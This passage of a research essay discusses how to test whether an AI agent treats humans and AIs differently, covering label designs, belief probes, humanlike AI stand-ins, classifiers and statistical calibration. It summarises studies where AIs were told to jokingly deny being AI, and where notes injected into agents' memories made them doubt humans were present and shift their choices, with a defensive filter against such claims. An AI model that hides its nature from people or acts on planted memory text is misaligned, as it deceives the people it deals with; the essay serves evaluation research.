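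q = (rate with no label − rate when labelled AI) / (rate when labelled human − rate when labelled AI).

This gives 16/20 = 0.8 for people and 4/20 = 0.2 for AIs, so the agent's balanced accuracy is 80%, measured without asking it any questions. The estimate needs a lot of data, though. Suppose that cooperation varies between games with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 games per condition, the standard error of q for people is about 0.13. If the label changed cooperation by only 5 points instead of 20, the standard error would be about 0.5, too large for the estimate to be useful. So when an agent treats people and AIs almost the same, its actions reveal little about whether it can tell them apart.

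The formula also assumes that the agent believes the labels and that leaving a label out has no effect of its own. Suppose the agent sometimes doubts a label that doesn't fit the co-player, so that it takes AIs labelled "human" for human only 75% of the time and people labelled "AI" for human 25% of the time. The cells for those two cases become 75% and 55%. The label now seems to account for 15 points and behaviour for 5, and nothing in the table looks wrong.

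Researchers have used part of this design with people as the subjects. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), groups of three people and one bot played ten rounds of a public goods game. The experiment varied both the bot's label (human or AI) and its strategy, which was to cooperate always, cooperate conditionally or contribute nothing. It found that the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but the label didn't, at least when players saw only anonymous group totals. Because the fourth player was always a bot, the experiment could separate the effect of the label from that of the strategy, but it couldn't show whether a real person's behaviour would have revealed that they were human.

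Adding real people creates new ways for the conditions to differ. *Playing Against the Machine* used the same software and payoffs for its games between people as for its games against GPT-5.2, to avoid comparing results across studies, but gave the two groups different amounts of time to chat. The company should keep the interface, time limits and payoffs the same in all six conditions. It should also tell its human participants the same thing about the agent every time, since people play differently when they think they're facing a machine.

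### Asking the agent what it believes

The company can ask the agent whether it believes its labels. After a series of trials, Wang and colleagues asked their agents to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely it was that at least one counterpart was a real human interacting with them in real time. The company would need to ask about each partner individually, and separately whether the agent thinks it is in a test.

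Asking an agent whether its co-player is human or artificial may itself make the agent suspicious. Asking after the last move keeps that suspicion from affecting the game. With a language-model agent, the company can also copy the conversation at round 10, ask the copy, and let the original continue playing. But the copy may work out an answer only because it was asked. In that case, the answer shows that the agent can infer what its co-player is, but not that it had already done so.

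Ballestero and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting what models write about the other player without being asked. Their categories include a human who may be using an AI, something that could be either, certainly a language model, a copy of the model itself, and no mention. But this method misses any belief the agent doesn't mention.

An agent's stated belief also may not be the one that drives its actions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models' explanations left out parts of the input that systematically affected their answers. The crossed design can check for this. If the agent says it is 95% sure that people are people and 95% sure that AIs are AIs, but q is 0.5 for both, it can tell them apart when asked but doesn't use this when it plays.

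Wang and colleagues have some indirect evidence that agents' stated beliefs about who is human and their behaviour change together. They added short notes to their agents' memories to make them doubt that anyone was human. In one version, they searched for and refined the notes that most lowered the agents' stated probabilities that others were human. These notes lowered the average choice in the one-for-one task to column 3.05, compared with 4.38 for notes picked at random from the starting set. Column 7 is an even split, and lower numbers favour the agent's own group. So the notes that most changed the agents' answers also changed their behaviour more, although a note could have affected each separately.

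Researchers with access to the agent's internal activations can train a probe to predict from them whether the co-player is human or AI, without asking the agent. They can also replace a human co-player with an AI halfway through a game, under the same name, and see whether the agent's play or stated belief changes.

### A disguise that worked on people

The company can measure the agent's belief to learn how much its stand-ins are distorting the test. To reduce the distortion, it has to make them harder to tell from people. Yan, Jin and colleagues tried this in group chats for *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026). Teams of three spent ten minutes ranking survival gear, debating what a self-driving car should do in an emergency, or inventing a film plot. Some teams included one or two AIs, and nobody had told the participants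 that this was possible.

The AIs were instructed to use casual language, keep replies to between 1 and 20 words, make occasional spelling mistakes and jokingly deny being AIs if asked. Each AI checked the chat about every 25 seconds, with the interval varying at random by up to a quarter, and posted half the time. If two AIs tried to speak at once, one waited another 10 seconds. No AI could send more than three messages in a row.

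Afterwards, 786 participants judged their teammates.

| Teammate | Judged human | Judged AI | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (685 judgments) | 358 | 217 | 110 |
| Human (887 judgments) | 495 | 245 | 147 |

Balanced accuracy was about 52% without the "not sure" answers, which is compatible with guessing. Participants trusted the AIs slightly less than the humans, at 5.22 against 5.47 on a seven-point scale, but probably not because they had detected them. About half of the AIs had instructions to be argumentative and scored 4.87, while the supportive ones scored 5.57, higher than the humans.

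The disguise failed against a simple statistical model. Yan and colleagues gave the model summary measures of each teammate's messages, such as tone, vocabulary variety and the share of function words like "the" and "of". In teams of two people and one AI, it picked out the AI 95% of the time, compared with a third of the time by guessing. It did just as well without timing data. Reply delays didn't reliably distinguish AIs from people in those teams, so staggering the replies may have worked. Among other differences, the AIs used fewer function words and sounded more positive.

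The model had an advantage over participants because it learned from labelled examples of the same AIs. A language-model agent in its first game has no such examples, but it may be more attentive than a person in a ten-minute chat and may not assume that everyone is human. On the Inverse Turing Bench, detectors reading the same transcripts ranged from 40% to 89% accuracy. The company therefore can't assume that a disguise that fooled people or another model will also fool its agent.

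### Training a classifier to find the difference

A tester can look for the remaining clues by training a classifier on messages or moves from people and stand-ins, then checking whether it can tell which new ones came from people. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, did this for replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They had nine open-weight models, most of them small, imitate particular users in one-sentence replies. They then tested whether a classifier based on BERT, an older language model, could separate the imitations from real replies.

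When the models received only a description of the user's personality and style, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. These descriptions did little or nothing to make the models more convincing. Showing a model ten of the user's own replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Further training on the users' writing made some models harder to detect and others easier. Pagan and colleagues put accuracy at 70% to 80% even when every method was combined.

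If a classifier were right 75% of the time from a single-sentence reply and its errors were independent, a majority vote over five such replies would be right about 90% of the time. A fifty-round game gives an agent far more to read.

A classifier that can tell people from stand-ins proves that the two groups differ, but one that fails may simply be a poor classifier. If a classifier has balanced accuracy b, the total variation distance between the groups is at least 2b − 1, by the formula given earlier for the best possible detector. An accuracy of 75% therefore means a distance of at least 0.5, while an accuracy of 50% gives only a lower bound of 0, which holds for any two groups.

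Pagan and colleagues had each model write 20 versions of a reply and kept the one that a weak classifier, using features such as word count, punctuation and sentiment, scored as most human. The BERT classifier usually became 5 to 10 points less accurate on the chosen replies, but it never fell to chance. A tester who relied only on the weak classifier could have kept improving the stand-ins until that classifier failed, then declared them indistinguishable from people while BERT could still detect them.

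The company should therefore find out what its classifier can detect before trusting a null result. It could add a small known difference, such as an extra "please" in one of every ten messages, and see whether the classifier detects it. It could also check whether accuracy is still rising as the training data grows, which would mean the classifier hasn't learned everything it could.

A classifier that sees one reply at a time can also miss a lack of diversity across replies. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) warns that simulated responses can be less diverse than real ones even when they look more human individually. For example, a laid-back gamer is believable as a single customer, but a thousand in a row would not be. The paper recommends training a classifier to compare the full distributions of simulated and real responses, and updating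 it after every change to the simulator.

As with the war-game network, a classifier may use clues that the agent misses, and the distortion formula depends only on which co-players the agent itself believes are human. The classifier helps the company find clues to remove, but the company can tell whether removing them made a difference only from the agent's own beliefs and actions.

### What matching and hiding cost

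Testers can often remove a clue easily once they know about it, but the clues they don't know about remain. For example, the simulated customers in Seshadri and colleagues' experiment said "please" too often, which a tester can tell them to stop doing. After Pagan and colleagues improved their imitations, a classifier relied less on hashtags and emojis, and average word length became the most useful feature on all three platforms. Even with its humanlike prompt, GPT-5 passed for human with only 59% of its partners in the tangram game, whereas Jones and colleagues found that 84% of people with human partners recognised them as human.

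Making a stand-in harder to detect can also change what it says. A stand-in for a customer is no use to a company if it asks for the wrong things, even if it sounds right. Pagan and colleagues measured how close in meaning each imitation was to the real user's reply. On Bluesky, the median similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28 when they switched from personality descriptions to the setup that was hardest to detect, and it also fell on the other platforms.

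A stand-in can sound like a customer without being as hard to serve. *MIMESIS* (2026), which introduces its own simulator, compares an agent's success rates with simulated and real users on τ-bench tasks of similar difficulty. The average difference was 6.9 percentage points for its simulator and 18.8 for GPT-5.5. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) says a simulator should match the success rate with real users and also reproduce which interactions fail and how. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) recommends separate checks of whether a simulator behaves realistically and whether it supports the intended evaluation of agents. For the company, the second check is whether the stand-ins lead to the same treatment gap as people do.

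Some developers might go further and hide whether each co-player is human or artificial in actual use, for example by rewriting all messages in one style. This can close a treatment gap by making the agent treat people worse. In the earlier example, the agent that favours people cooperates with them in 76% of rounds. If rewriting makes it take 30% of each group for human, the gap disappears, but it then cooperates with people in only 52% of rounds. The agent would also lose information that it could use to help them.

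Real participants avoid most of these problems, but *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls real human interaction at the scale of such evaluations "expensive and slow". Studies also lose data from many participants. Yan and colleagues enrolled 905 people and could use data from 786. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, 59 of 168 recruits didn't finish, some because their partner had disconnected. In the crossed design, 100 games in each of the three conditions with people would need 300 participants, or about 460 recruits at that dropout rate.

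### Correcting a large simulated test with a few people

The company could run most games with stand-ins and use a small number of people to correct the result. Hullman and colleagues describe this as statistical calibration. The tester chooses a random sample of the scenarios and runs them with both people and stand-ins. The difference between the two then corrects the average from the much larger simulated test:

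corrected average = average for all stand-ins + (average for people − average for stand-ins in the shared scenarios).

Suppose the agent cooperates in 48% of rounds with stand-ins across 2,000 scenarios. People also play 100 of those scenarios, and in these the agent cooperates in 77% of rounds with people and 50% with stand-ins. Adding this 27-point difference to the 48% gives a corrected average of 75%. If the agent cooperates in 44% of rounds with AIs, the estimated gap is 31 points, compared with 4 without the correction.

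This works even if the stand-ins are unrealistic, because the tests with people measure the error. But the correction is reliable only if enough people take part, the shared scenarios represent the rest, and the participants represent the people the agent will meet. It also applies only to the agent tested. An updated model may be better at spotting stand-ins, so the company would have to measure the error again.

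How many people do the stand-ins save? Hullman and colleagues describe a refinement that weights the simulated data by how well it predicts the human data. With a very large simulated test, the standard variance formula gives

effective number of people = actual number / (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the results for people and stand-ins in the same scenarios. At a correlation of 0.35, 100 people are worth 114. Doubling their value takes a correlation of about 0.71. The gains so far have been modest. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions. In another, the gain was up to 14%.

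So calibration is useful mainly for finding large errors, and the company still can't replace most of its participants if it needs a precise estimate. If cooperation varies between games by 20 points, 100 people are enough to show that a test is off by 27 points, but not that it is off by 2.

A cheaper alternative is to show that the stand-ins behave much like people in a few cases and then trust them everywhere else. Hullman and colleagues argue that this can't guarantee valid results, because even small errors distort the results when they are related to whatever the study compares. They cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate but gave an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, instead of 95%. The company's test is especially vulnerable to such errors because it compares people with AIs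 and simulates only the people.

### Telling the agent the truth

The rival approach is to give the agent a trustworthy record of whether its co-player is human or artificial, instead of disguising anyone. Wang and colleagues propose protected records that would draw on personal metadata. The software around the agent would restore these records if they changed unexpectedly.

The study tested a simpler method, a filter that scanned text entering the agent's profile or memory for unverifiable claims about identity, such as "no real humans are present". The filter replaced them with a note that the agent couldn't verify its counterpart's identity and would follow the labels in the task. The agents then went back to treating the two groups alike, so protecting a label can preserve its effect. The study couldn't show whether verification works, because there were no real people to verify.

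Verified records let the company measure how the agent treats people and AIs when it doesn't have to guess which is which. This is the right test if the agent will always have such records when deployed. To check whether the agent relies on the record or on writing style, the company can include people who write like machines and AIs that write like people. If the agent treats a verified person worse because their messages are tidy, it is still relying on style despite the record.

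But these tests can't show how well the agent detects people without a record, or what it does when a record is missing or wrong. They also don't work when software stands in for people. An accurate record would identify the stand-in as software, and a forged one is another false label, which the agent may doubt if the messages don't fit it.

A company can verify its own customers by checking their accounts, but when its agent bargains with a stranger on another firm's platform, there may be no record it can trust.
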